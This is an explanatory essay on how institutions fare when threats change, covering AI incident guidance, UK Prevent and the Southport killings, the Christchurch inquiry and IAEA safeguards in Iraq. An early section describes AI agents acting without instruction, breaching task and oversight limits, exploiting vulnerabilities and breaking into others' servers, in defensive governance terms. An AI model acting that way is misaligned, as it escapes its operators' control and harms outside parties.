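# How institutions built against one kind of threat perform when the threat changes

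## Threat models and the institutions built on them

Governments and companies have many bodies that are meant to prevent or limit one sort of harm, such as counterterrorism agencies, nuclear inspectorates, financial regulators, health ministries with a pandemic plan, and more recently institutes and company teams that deal with artificial intelligence. Each works from a threat model, a set of assumptions about who or what will cause harm, why, by what route and with what means. These bodies often do not change when the danger does. When a body's mandate, detection, countermeasures or plans assume a different danger from the one it faces, it has a threat-model mismatch. People usually wait until something has gone wrong to ask how much protection the mismatch removed and whether anyone in the body's place could have done better.

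The term "threat model" comes from computer security. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS*, a book on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, describes a threat model as a statement of the resources designers expect an attacker to have and the attacks they expect him to make. Rescorla gives the example of an office safe that nobody can break. Someone who has hidden a video camera in the room can still read the owner's papers whenever he takes them out. The safe works as its maker promised, but it was built to protect against a burglar with a drill.

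Every threat model leaves something out, often for good reason. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes standing guidance for people who design internet protocols, which is to assume that the attacker controls nearly the whole communications channel but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. The second assumption is there because it is extraordinarily difficult to protect anyone whose own computer is compromised. The model stops matching the threat when the omitted case becomes common or harmful and nobody reconsiders leaving it out.

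### Adversaries, hazards and AI systems

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to. It separates adaptive risks, which come from people who can change their behaviour in response to protective measures, from non-adaptive risks, which do not react. A terrorist who can study the guards' rota is an adaptive risk, while a tornado is non-adaptive. The lexicon is less consistent about the word "hazard". It states that a hazard, unlike a threat, is not directed at anything, but then defines an "intentional hazard", with cyberattacks as the example. The narrower sense, a source of harm without intent, such as a virus, a storm or a technical failure, is more useful for comparing institutions.

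Defenders partly decide who counts as an adversary. Kent, writing on internet routing security, defines an adversary as an entity perceived as malicious relative to a system's security policy, and leaves that judgement to the people responsible for the system.

AI governance mainly divides threats into misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operator's intentions and the operator cannot readily correct or stop it. Writers differ on how much control must be lost. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applies the term when a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the undesired outcomes. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for responding once prevention has failed, is concerned with systems that operate outside anyone's control,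 a much more serious situation.

US agencies have defined a narrower category, the control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the official American term for AI since a recent executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The guidance covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and the action breaches the limits set on its task or on human oversight. If an attacker plants text that hijacks the agent,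 the agencies treat what follows as instructed, so a control incident is not the primary explanation. They also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions from anyone.

An agent of this kind fits neither category in the 2010 DHS lexicon. The lexicon reserves "adaptive risk" for threats that humans cause on purpose, and it describes technological hazards as not changing in response to protective measures. But NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Such an agent can get around defences even though no person intends harm, a possibility the lexicon's drafters had little reason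 to provide for in 2010.

### Where an institution stores its threat model

Few institutions write down their threat model in one place. Most of it is spread across their ordinary working arrangements. The mandate is the most basic of these because it determines which cases the institution handles. A harm outside the mandate may never get a file, a budget line or a responsible officer.

An institution's threat model also shapes what its staff look for and count. Johnson and Madin, in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy*, recall that American intelligence in Vietnam long relied on measures of conventional war, such as body counts and captured weapons, and only belatedly turned to the nationalist sentiment driving the insurgency. The numbers may well have been accurate, but they were suited to a different kind of war. Detection that looks for intruders has a similar blind spot with AI agents.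 *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, notes that a legitimate account can have permission to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. A monitor that checks only who has logged in would miss the unauthorised uses.

Countermeasures also depend on assumptions about the threat, some far more than others. DHS distinguishes measures that reduce the threat, the target's vulnerability, or the consequences. A deterrent reduces the threat by instilling fear, doubt or anxiety in a potential attacker, so it does nothing about a flood. A backup generator reduces the consequences of a power cut whether a bomb or a storm caused it.

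The same holds for the events that an institution plans for and rehearses. Omand, a former head of Britain's Home Office, observes in *The Terrorist Threat to the UK in the Post–9/11 Decade* that emergency planning for terrorism will also be useful against other threats and hazards, so much so that the two sets of arrangements are hard to separate. Planners who prepare for the wrong emergency may still have ambulances in the right place, but they can reuse less of a plan that consists mostly of steps against one cause.

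Routines, meaning what an institution rewards and what it learns from, are the least visible of the five. Johnson and Madin argue that standard procedures, competition for promotion, sunk costs and budget fights keep organisations focused on past events and past successes. An officer who has spent twenty years on one danger has a career stake in its importance. Johnson and Madin concede that this rigidity has its uses, since people can plan and invest around an institution only if it stays roughly the same from year to year.

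The five places need not agree. Before Pearl Harbor, according to the historian David Kahn, whom Johnson and Madin quote, the naval air defence plan for Hawaii warned of a dawn assault. Senior officials all but excluded an attack there, partly because they thought it would be suicidal for Japan to fight a power as superior as the United States. The Pacific Fleet's readiness followed the officials' beliefs rather than the plan. Anyone who examined only the planning documents would have found no mismatch between the expected threat and the real one.

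### Three ways for the danger to change

The threat to the papers in the office safe can change. The thief who used to drill may install a camera instead, or a colleague who knows the combination may start selling documents. The threat may also be an accident, such as a burst pipe that soaks the papers.

Security bodies have most practice with a known adversary who adopts a new method, like the thief with the camera. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing the timing, target, resources or method of an attack to get round a countermeasure they have seen. They may have to wait, spend more, expose themselves to surveillance or settle for a lesser target, and a countermeasure that forces any of these on them has achieved something even if the attack goes ahead. But DHS warns that a countermeasure can also steer an adversary towards an attack that is more likely to succeed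 or has worse consequences.

When an institution faces a new adversary, its knowledge of the old one loses value and may mislead, because the two can differ in aims, organisation and tolerance for risk. Agencies shaped by the Cold War were in this position before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The weak point is often the institution's mandate, which may not cover the new threat. For example, an employee who knows the combination to a safe is the concern of the personnel department, which is not responsible for protecting the safe.

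Deterrence, investigation and intelligence-gathering all presuppose an adversary. An institution built against people therefore has more to replace when it faces harm without an adversary than an institution that moves from one hazard to another. The latter can also struggle, as British planners with an influenza plan did when Covid-19 came, but it never depended on finding a culprit. An AI agent that oversteps its task resembles a hazard in having no hostile intent, but it can adapt to countermeasures as a thief does.

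### What a change in the mix costs

Suppose a hypothetical institution faces 1,000 cases a year, 900 of threat A and 100 of threat B. It stops 80% of A and 10% of B, which makes 720 + 10 = 730 cases, or 73% overall. If the mix then changes to 500 of each and the institution still stops the same share of each threat, it stops 400 + 50 = 450 cases, or 45%.

The institution still catches 80% of A cases. If its mandate covers only A, its annual report will look better, because missed A cases fall from 180 to 100. Missed B cases rise from 90 to 450, but the report includes them only if someone decided beforehand to count them.

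A generalist with the same budget might stop 50% of both A and B. Officials would call its remit "all-hazards", a term that in the US Department of Energy's *All-Hazard Risk Assessment* covers everything from accidents and space weather to pandemics and acts of war. If B makes up a share *b* of cases, the specialist stops 0.8(1 − *b*) + 0.1*b*, or 0.8 − 0.7*b*. That drops below the generalist's 0.5 once *b* exceeds 0.3/0.7, about 43%. Below that share the specialist is the better choice, so it was the right design for the original 90/10 world, where it stops 73% of cases and the generalist stops 50%.

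Counting cases treats them all as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose one case of B does *s* times the harm of one case of A. Replacing the specialist with the generalist loses 30 points of protection against A and gains 40 against B, so the generalist prevents more harm when 0.4*bs* is greater than 0.3(1 − *b*). The crossing point is therefore *b* = 3/(4*s* + 3). It is 43%, as before, when B and A are equally harmful, 13% when B is five times as harmful, 7% when it is ten times as harmful, and 60% when it is half as harmful. In the original mix, where B makes up 10% of cases, the generalist prevents more harm once a case of B is more than 6.75 times as harmful as a case of A. A rare but catastrophic threat can therefore justify a generalist even when the specialist would stop more cases.

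The example assumes that the mix of threats does not depend on what the institution does, which favors the specialist when the threats come from adversaries. Unlike viruses, people may switch to B because A is well guarded. If switching were effortless, they would all choose B, and the specialist's overall rate would fall to 10% while the generalist's stayed at 50%. The specialist usually does better than that because threat shifting is difficult.

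### Would the right threat model have done better?

A fairer test of foresight than the fall from 73% to 45% is whether a body with the right threat model and the same resources would have done better. Another invented design, a specialist in B that stops 80% of B and 10% of A, allows this comparison.

| Share of all cases stopped (invented numbers) | 90% A, 10% B | 50% A, 50% B | 10% A, 90% B |
|---|---|---|---|
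| Specialist in A | 73% | 45% | 17% |
| Generalist | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Specialist in B | 17% | 45% | 73% |

The specialist in A stops 73% of cases when the mix of threats is 90/10 and 45% when it is 50/50. Perfect foresight would have recovered only five of those 28 points, because the best result available from any of the three designs also falls, from 73% to 50%. At 10/90 the specialist in A stops only 17% of cases, while the best design stops 73%, and the wrong threat model accounts for that gap.

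The same care applies to real cases, where the "right" threat model has to be one that people could have reached from what they knew at the time. The comparison must also count whatever the better-informed body would have let through on the old threat. Both bodies must have the same resources, because many failures come from a lack of money, and a better threat model does not by itself provide the money for a higher state of readiness. Johnson and Madin cite Richard Betts, who studied surprise attacks and found that political or financial constraints limited most of the West's options for reducing its vulnerability.

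The test matters because the famous cases are a biased sample. A state might prevent 99 disasters out of 100, as Johnson and Madin remark, but its successes would rarely make the news. Someone who studies only the disasters that occurred sees an institution that failed every time. Hindsight makes this worse, because the correct warning stands out after the event and it is easy to forget how many others the institution received that came to nothing.

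Johnson and Madin argue that states tend to adapt to new threats only after a disaster. They test this on an existing list, from the US Air War College, of seven turning points in American security policy since the Second World War. By their count, all seven followed disasters that the United States had neither expected nor prepared for, with three partial exceptions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of turning points includes only large changes. It leaves out gradual adaptation that worked and disasters that changed nothing. Johnson and Madin also define disaster loosely. They count the collapse of the Soviet Union, which they call the opposite of a disaster for the United States, largely because of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

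They call it a "minitest" and ask for a better test, such as comparing pairs of otherwise similar cases in which one adapted successfully and the other did not. Such pairs are the closest that historical evidence can come to holding resources equal while the threat model varies.

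## How counterterrorism bodies decide which cases are theirs

When an institution receives a report, an official compares it with the definition in the institution's mandate and either takes the case or closes it. The official can err by closing a dangerous case that does not fit the definition, or by pursuing people who were never going to hurt anyone. Counterterrorism is a good field for studying both errors because its definitions depend on motive and because public inquiries have reviewed the case files after attacks that the agencies did not stop.

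British law broadly defines terrorism as the use or threat of serious violence or damage for certain purposes, as Anderson explains in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025). The act must be intended both to influence the government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Somebody who kills strangers because killing fascinates him has no such cause, so the law does not class him as a terrorist, however many people he kills.

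### From a referral to a Channel panel

Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, wrote his report as interim commissioner for Prevent, the government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Prevent began in 2003 and dealt only with Islamist terrorism. In 2011 ministers extended it to every form of terrorism, including that of the extreme right. Since 2015 schools, councils, health bodies, prisons and police forces have had a legal duty to consider the need to keep people from being drawn into terrorism. A teacher who worries about a pupil can refer him to the police, and the case then goes through these steps:

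1. A police intelligence unit checks the person against its records and recommends what to do.
2. A counterterrorism case officer makes a first assessment, and a supervisor decides whether to close the case or look further. Current guidance sets a low bar, a reasonable suspicion of a Prevent issue, "however minor".
3. If the case stays open, the officer gathers more information.
4. The officer and supervisor apply the test in the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, which is whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. If not, they close the case and direct the person to other services.
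5. If the person meets the test, the case goes to a Channel panel, a monthly local meeting of the council, police, schools, health services and social services. The panel decides whether to adopt it.

The threshold a case must meet rises as it progresses, so that officers can look into a weak case before they judge it. When they close a case after the first assessment, they have judged it on little more than the referral and what was already on file.

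A person can meet the statutory test without already holding an ideology, because the test concerns whether they may be drawn into terrorism. But much of the support offered through Channel is still based on the assumption that the problem is ideological. A panel can arrange help with schooling, housing or mental health, and it can also bring in a mentor, though Anderson notes that mentors' expertise is usually ideological or theological. All of this support is voluntary. Among people in adopted cases whose answer officials had recorded, 45% did not consent to support in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025).

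### What people refer and what Channel takes

That year the police received 8,778 referrals, a record at the time. About 80% left the process before any panel discussed them, and the police directed most of those to schools, health services, councils or other bodies. The chance of adoption depended heavily on the type of concern.

| Type of concern, year to March 2025 | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
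|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist extremism | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| No ideology, but another susceptibility to radicalisation | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |
| All other types (by subtraction) | 1,184 | 296 | 25% |

The two "no ideology" groups together made up 56% of referrals and had an adoption rate of 7%. These figures don't show whether officers correctly found that most of these people were not at risk of radicalisation, or turned away people who were dangerous but had no ideology. Finding out would require tracking what happened to people after their cases were closed.

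Referrals have since risen again, reaching 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme*. Of these, 2,103 concerned the extreme right and 860 concerned Islamist extremism. Another 8% were in a category for people fascinated with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. Referrals in this category peaked at 286 between April and June 2025 and fell to 183 over the next three months, which the Home Office thinks may reflect the school holidays, according to The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (2026).

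The share of Prevent referrals linked to a clear, dominant extremist ideology fell from 73% in 2017 to 30% in the year to September 2025, according to *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*, a press release from the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. Referrals reflect what worries teachers and police officers, not the mix of attacks. The government still regards Islamist terrorism as the country's main terrorist threat, although it accounts for 8% of referrals.

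### The Southport referrals

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, at a children's dance class in Southport, England. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. According to The Political Quarterly, before the first referral he had admitted repeatedly taking a knife to his former school intending to stab someone, and had searched the internet for school massacres. Police judged that there was no counterterrorism concern. An assessor recommended sending the case for further information gathering, but officers never did. They closed all three referrals without putting him before a Channel panel. The BBC's *Prevent missed chances with Southport killer, says review* reports that they did so each time because he did not seem to have an ideology.

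The *Prevent learning review*, which the Home Office commissioned jointly with the police and released in February 2025, examined those decisions. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told MPs the reviewer had found that officers focused too much on the absence of a distinct ideology and too little on the repeated referrals and the killer's history of violence (The Independent, *Too much focus by Prevent on Southport killer's 'absence of ideology'*, 2025).

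Anderson's reading suggests that the law was not the main obstacle. He says the school had presented the police with a troubled teenager who already showed violent characteristics and an interest in terrorism, and that Channel could deal with such concerns. He believes the police should at least have gathered more information, though he left individual fault to the public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford. Fulford went further in April 2026. He found that regional counterterrorism police ought to have referred Rudakubana to a panel on all three occasions, given the information they should have had, as Police Professional's *'Fundamental failure' by police and agencies to assess risk* reports. So officers applied a narrower mandate than the statute gave them. They expected a future terrorist to have a cause, and they closed Rudakubana's case when he did not fit that expectation.

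Closing the case did more damage because other bodies thought Prevent had it. In December 2019 Lancashire Constabulary's community safety team took the view that Prevent became the lead agency as soon as somebody made a referral. Fulford found a "disturbing lack of clarity" about who was in charge, which persisted through the inquiry's hearings. Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds "catastrophic" failures by multiple agencies* quotes his description of a "merry-go-round" of referrals and assessments between public bodies. A specialist body that accepts only a narrow range of cases can therefore leave a person worse protected than its own caseload suggests, if other agencies stop work when they refer him and do not start again when he comes back.

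Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme, objects in its *Prevent Learning Review* to calling Southport a Prevent failure, because this ignores the rest of the counterterrorism system. The inquiry's findings partly support this objection, since they blame many agencies, but they do not excuse the three closures.

### Whether Channel would have changed the outcome

Prevent did badly on detection compared with what a body with the right threat model and the same resources would have done. Noticing Rudakubana did not require hindsight, since his school had referred him to Prevent three times and an assessor had proposed the obvious next step, which would have taken little more than an officer's time.

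It is harder to say whether a panel would have stopped him. The best comparison is Ali Harbi Ali, whose case Anderson also reviewed and who was the sort of person Prevent was designed for. Harbi Ali's school referred him in 2014 over signs of Islamist extremism. The police passed the case to a panel, which adopted it and offered him a mentor. He hid his beliefs at their first meeting, and the further meetings that the police had commissioned never took place. In October 2021 he murdered the MP Sir David Amess. Anderson found many errors in the handling of the case after the panel's decision, but concluded that even without them, nobody could be sure that Prevent would have recognised how radicalised Harbi Ali had become, let alone averted a crime several years later.

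Screening correctly sent Harbi Ali to the programme, which then failed. Rudakubana never reached it. If he had, and he or his parents had consented, he would have been offered a mentor, and a group of agencies would have reviewed his case every month. There was a real chance that this would have made a difference, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how large.

Fulford's overall verdict was much firmer. He said the attack "could have been – and should have been – prevented", as Arrowsmith reported in *Southport Inquiry* (2026). But that verdict covers every agency that dealt with Rudakubana, and a better definition in Prevent would not have corrected all their failures. Lancashire Constabulary, for example, accepted that it had an opportunity to arrest him on 17 March 2022 and did not adequately assess the risk he posed.

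### Christchurch, where no referral arrived

On 15 March 2019 an Australian far-right terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 51 people. A Royal Commission of Inquiry reported in 2020. The *Royal Commission of Inquiry report consolidated summary of findings* (2021), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, includes both the commission's criticism of the country's counterterrorism agencies and a finding that largely clears them, though people often cite only one of the two.

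Until May 2018, when the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service started a project to establish a baseline picture of other threats, the agencies had concentrated almost exclusively on Islamist extremism. The commission called this inappropriate because they had made no informed assessment of terrorism from other ideologies, and nobody had decided, for the system as a whole, to keep the existing allocation without one. This criticism would not have applied to an agency that had studied the other threats and still put most of its staff on Islamist terrorism.

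The commission found that this concentration did not contribute to the failure to detect the attacker. Of the information public agencies held, only an email he sent to the Parliamentary Service just before the attack could or should have alerted them. The commission found no failure to share information. Ten of the 217 agencies in the wider public sector held some information about him, and only three of those ten worked on counterterrorism, according to the Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry. The Conversation's *The Christchurch commission's call to improve social cohesion* reports that the commission attributed his escape from notice mainly to his own operational security, the legal limits on counterterrorism work and the agencies' small capacity. Lawfare quotes the commission as saying there was "no plausible way" to have detected him "except by chance".

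This is close to a formal use of the counterfactual test, and the commission was right to separate a bad allocation from a harmful one. Still, an agency that does not watch the far right will hold few files on it, so finding little in those files is weak evidence about what a better-directed agency would have found. The commission met this difficulty when it considered whether officials would have investigated further if they had seen comments the attacker posted on Facebook. It noted concerns that questioning people about private comments might have been disproportionate, but declined to answer because the comments had never come to official attention and the issue was hypothetical.

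Rogers (2026), in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, raises the same weakness. Rogers, a security scholar at Massey University, draws on *He Told Us*, a book in which Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski trace the attacker's online life through his posts. Rogers argues that the commission narrowed its task from what agencies should have known to what information they held, so nobody could be at fault. He thinks the new evidence would "absolutely" change the outcome. The published terms of reference are broader than Rogers suggests, since they cover information "provided or otherwise available" to the agencies. How much broader depends on whether a social media post counts as available to an agency that is not looking there. Finding the posts afterwards, when the author's name is known, is also far easier than picking him out beforehand from everyone who wrote in a similar way.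 The commission's finding is well supported on what was in the agencies' files, but less so on what the same number of officers might have discovered if they had been directed differently.

One public body, the police, did consider the attacker's case, when he applied for a firearms licence. The commission found that they had fallen short of the required standards in administering the licensing system. Their manuals gave no coherent guidance on applicants who could not offer a near relative for an in-person interview. The police accepted a gaming friend and the friend's parent as referees without adequately checking how well either knew him. Licensing officers can do these checks properly without working out an applicant's ideology.

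Before the Southport attack, a school repeatedly referred the future attacker to a counterterrorism body, which closed the case each time. A wider definition of which cases qualify can keep a case like that open. It would not have helped in Christchurch, where no one had reported the attacker and the agencies were focused on other threats.

### What a wider filter costs

Britain has since widened Prevent's intake. Guidance from February 2026 states that a clear ideology is "not mandatory" for a referral (Home Office, *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report*, 2026). Officers also use a new assessment framework, and they now need a senior officer's approval to close a repeat referral, a rule that would have applied to Rudakubana.

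These changes do not alter the legal definition of terrorism. Anderson recommended that Prevent remain open to people without a fixed ideology whose crimes could closely resemble terrorism. Removing the Terrorism Act's requirement that violence be meant to advance a cause would be a much bigger change. Any serious violence meant to intimidate the public could then count as terrorism, which might include a gang's campaign of shootings as well as an attack like Southport.

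Under the retained definition, however, terrorism still requires a cause, and the 2015 Act still requires officers to believe that a person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. Officers can therefore refer a boy to Channel for a fixation on violence alone only if they think he may adopt a cause, or if they interpret the Act broadly.

The main objection to widening the filter is statistical. Since 2015 the police have triaged more than 66,000 Prevent referrals. Anderson's footnotes list 11 people known to Prevent at some stage who went on to commit terrorist or other very serious offences or, in one case, a hostage-taking whose motive nobody could confirm. That is about one for every 6,000 referrals, but the rate is crude because the list may be incomplete, some people were referred more than once, and Harbi Ali's referral predates 2015. The calculation below therefore also uses a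 rate ten times as high.

Suppose an assessment flags 90% of future attackers and 10% of everyone else. Both figures are invented, and they are optimistic for a forecast of rare violence by teenagers.

| Results from 66,000 referrals | If 11 are future attackers | If 110 are future attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers flagged | 10 | 99 |
| Other people flagged | 6,599 | 6,589 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.15% | 1.5% |

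If a share *p* of referrals are future attackers, and the assessment flags a share *h* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the share of flags that are correct is *hp*/(*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, and raising *h* hardly helps. For half the flags to be correct at one attacker per 6,000 referrals, the assessment could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 6,700.

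If Channel had adopted the 4,917 "no ideology" referrals in the year to March 2025 at the same rate as extreme right-wing ones, it would have taken about 1,670 of them instead of 330, and its total caseload would have nearly doubled. The 4,917 referrals would include fewer than one future attacker at a rate of one in 6,000, or about eight at one in 600.

Many of the extra cases would be children. People aged 11 to 15 accounted for 36% of referrals that year, and 14% of referrals were for people with a recorded autism spectrum disorder. A counterterrorism file on a harmless child is an intrusion even if no action follows. Amnesty International UK calls Prevent ineffective and discriminatory, and points out that 80% of referrals did not need Channel. That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of those referrals went on to other services and the police kept a few whose risk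 was too high for Prevent.

The base-rate argument counts as much against referring people with an ideology as people without one, unless those with an ideology pose a much higher risk, which the published figures do not show. Five of the 11 offenders in Anderson's footnotes committed crimes that were not classed as terrorism. A programme that screened out everyone whose violence might lack an ideological motive could miss those five.

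The calculation does show that the response to a flag has to be light. If 99 flags in 100 are wrong, detaining or secretly monitoring everyone flagged would be indefensible. Offering a troubled 14-year-old help at school, which he can refuse, might be worthwhile even if he would never have hurt anyone. Much of the dispute over false alarms is about whether a referral to counterterrorism police can ever be as harmless as that offer.

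### The case for another service

Some critics want more done about violence-fixated children, but preferably not through counterterrorism. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) finds that 71% of child referrals to Prevent had no clear ideology. At least 65% of those from schools and colleges went back to education settings, and in 93% of these cases the child got no support from Prevent. The commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, proposes that local safeguarding teams, with counterterrorism police as members, assess such children and direct them to suitable help. GB News reports that Fulford's inquiry similarly recommended a single agency or structure for children and young people who pose a high risk of serious harm.

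Using a safeguarding team has a clear advantage over widening the terrorism mandate. The team can act when a boy has a knife and says he intends to use it, without first deciding what he believes, and can help him without giving him a counterterrorism label. If he later takes up a cause, the police will already be involved in his case.

Anderson supports combining the two approaches. He wants Prevent to keep accepting these cases now, while the government explores placing it within a wider violence-prevention system, behind what he calls a "big front door". This order seems safer, because if Prevent stopped accepting them before a separate service existed, more children would be sent back to the schools that had asked for help. A new agency with its own entry test would also create another boundary that cases could straddle, unless the same team received every referral and sorted them first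 by danger and then by motive.

So far the UK government has tested the connection between services on a small scale. From April 2025 nine councils held monthly meetings to check that people who left Prevent, and posed a risk of violence but were not a terrorist concern, reached another service. They handled about 50 cases in a year. In the year to March 2025 the police had directed 4,363 people elsewhere without a panel. A Home Office taskforce is now working on a broader approach, alongside the second phase of Fulford's inquiry, which the government expects to conclude in 2027.

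The criteria for Channel are still unsettled. In November 2026 the National Audit Office found that the Home Office and counterterrorism police disagreed about when someone fascinated by extreme violence should qualify. Panels are discussing more borderline cases, and the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warns of inconsistent decisions between local authorities, so a person's chance of support may depend on where they live. A shortage of central funding does not explain this, because the Home Office left 28% of its £23.4 million Prevent budget unspent in 2025–26, its sixth consecutive underspend.

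## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq's undeclared programme

In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material in civil use, had little more than press speculation to suggest that Iraq had a weapons programme. Its inspectors checked the uranium that Iraq had declared, and Iraq had not diverted any of it. Instead, Iraq was secretly building a separate supply, partly on the site the inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA spent six years changing what it looked for and what it had the right to see.

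### The threat in the 1972 model agreement

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its objective is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons or to unknown purposes. The agency relies mainly on accounting, supported by seals and surveillance. These safeguards address the threat that a government will secretly take material from a known stock.

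A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a sudden diversion of that amount, so it determines how often they visit. The IAEA bases this goal on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition and apply where the agency has not ruled out secret nuclear activities.

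| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not irradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
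| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

### Why the accounts can balance during a secret programme

Inspectors divide a country's nuclear plants into accounting areas and calculate the following for each area and period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and ends with 210 kg. The material unaccounted for is 200 + 60 − 50 − 210 = 0. During the same year, the government makes 15 kg of plutonium from undeclared uranium at a secret site. This is nearly two significant quantities, but it does not enter any of the four terms, so the material unaccounted for is still zero.

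In practice, a plant that handles powders and liquids will nearly always have some material unaccounted for, because its measurements are imperfect. Inspectors therefore test whether the unaccounted-for amount is larger than measurement error can explain, and they usually set the test to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The next table applies a 5% test to the invented plant, assuming normally distributed errors, first with a standard error of 5 kg in the balance and then with 2 kg, using better instruments.

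| Chance that the test raises an alarm | Standard error 5 kg | Standard error 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| The state diverts 8 kg from the plant | 48% | 99% |
| The state diverts nothing and makes 15 kg elsewhere | 5% | 5% |

Better instruments double the chance of detecting the diversion but don't change the chance of detecting the secret site. The 5% in the bottom row is only the false-alarm rate, and an alarm there would send inspectors to search a plant where nothing was missing.

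A state can also hide production inside a plant that inspectors visit. It can irradiate undeclared uranium in a declared reactor to make plutonium, then remove the material. The declared fuel is all still there, so the accounts balance in this case too.

### What the agency could visit in Iraq

Douglas Hurd, the UK foreign secretary, told Parliament that Iraq had declared four facilities for inspection, all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad: two research reactors, a fuel fabrication plant and a store. Thorne (1992), who served on the agency's post-war Action Team, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors came twice a year and saw areas covering not much more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, says in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL,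 that Iraqi escorts took the earlier inspectors to two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built against air attack, surrounded the site, and the inspectors did not know what was happening behind the banks.

The model agreement gave inspectors little scope to find undeclared activity. On routine inspections they could visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance and look only at the records kept for safeguards. They had to keep inspections to the minimum and normally gave between a day and a week's notice. If the agency thought a state's information was inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed the state's agreement to enter. In a dispute it could turn to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it.

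The 1972 text gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The Washington Institute, a think tank, describes the agency as having had the right to inspect only declared sites, which is accurate for routine visits but doesn't describe its full mandate. Prevent's officers similarly worked to a narrower mandate than their statute gave them, but the nuclear inspectors had a better excuse because the 1972 text gave them hardly any means of carrying out their wider duty.

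Governments had wanted safeguards to work this way. Baute, then head of the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline IRAQ* (2004) that the international community seemed convinced that states which had joined the treaty would keep their promises. He says it was a mistake "of the whole community" not to look for states that were deceiving the system through undeclared work.

### What inspectors found in 1991

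In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and related plants and to admit inspectors. The first team arrived at Tuwaitha in May. Perricos, one of the inspectors, found a large development area that no inspector had entered before. Its physics building held huge magnets, which his Iraqi hosts said were physics experiments. Tuwaitha was in fact the centre for Iraq's experimental work on plutonium and on two methods of enriching uranium (Physics Today, 1992).

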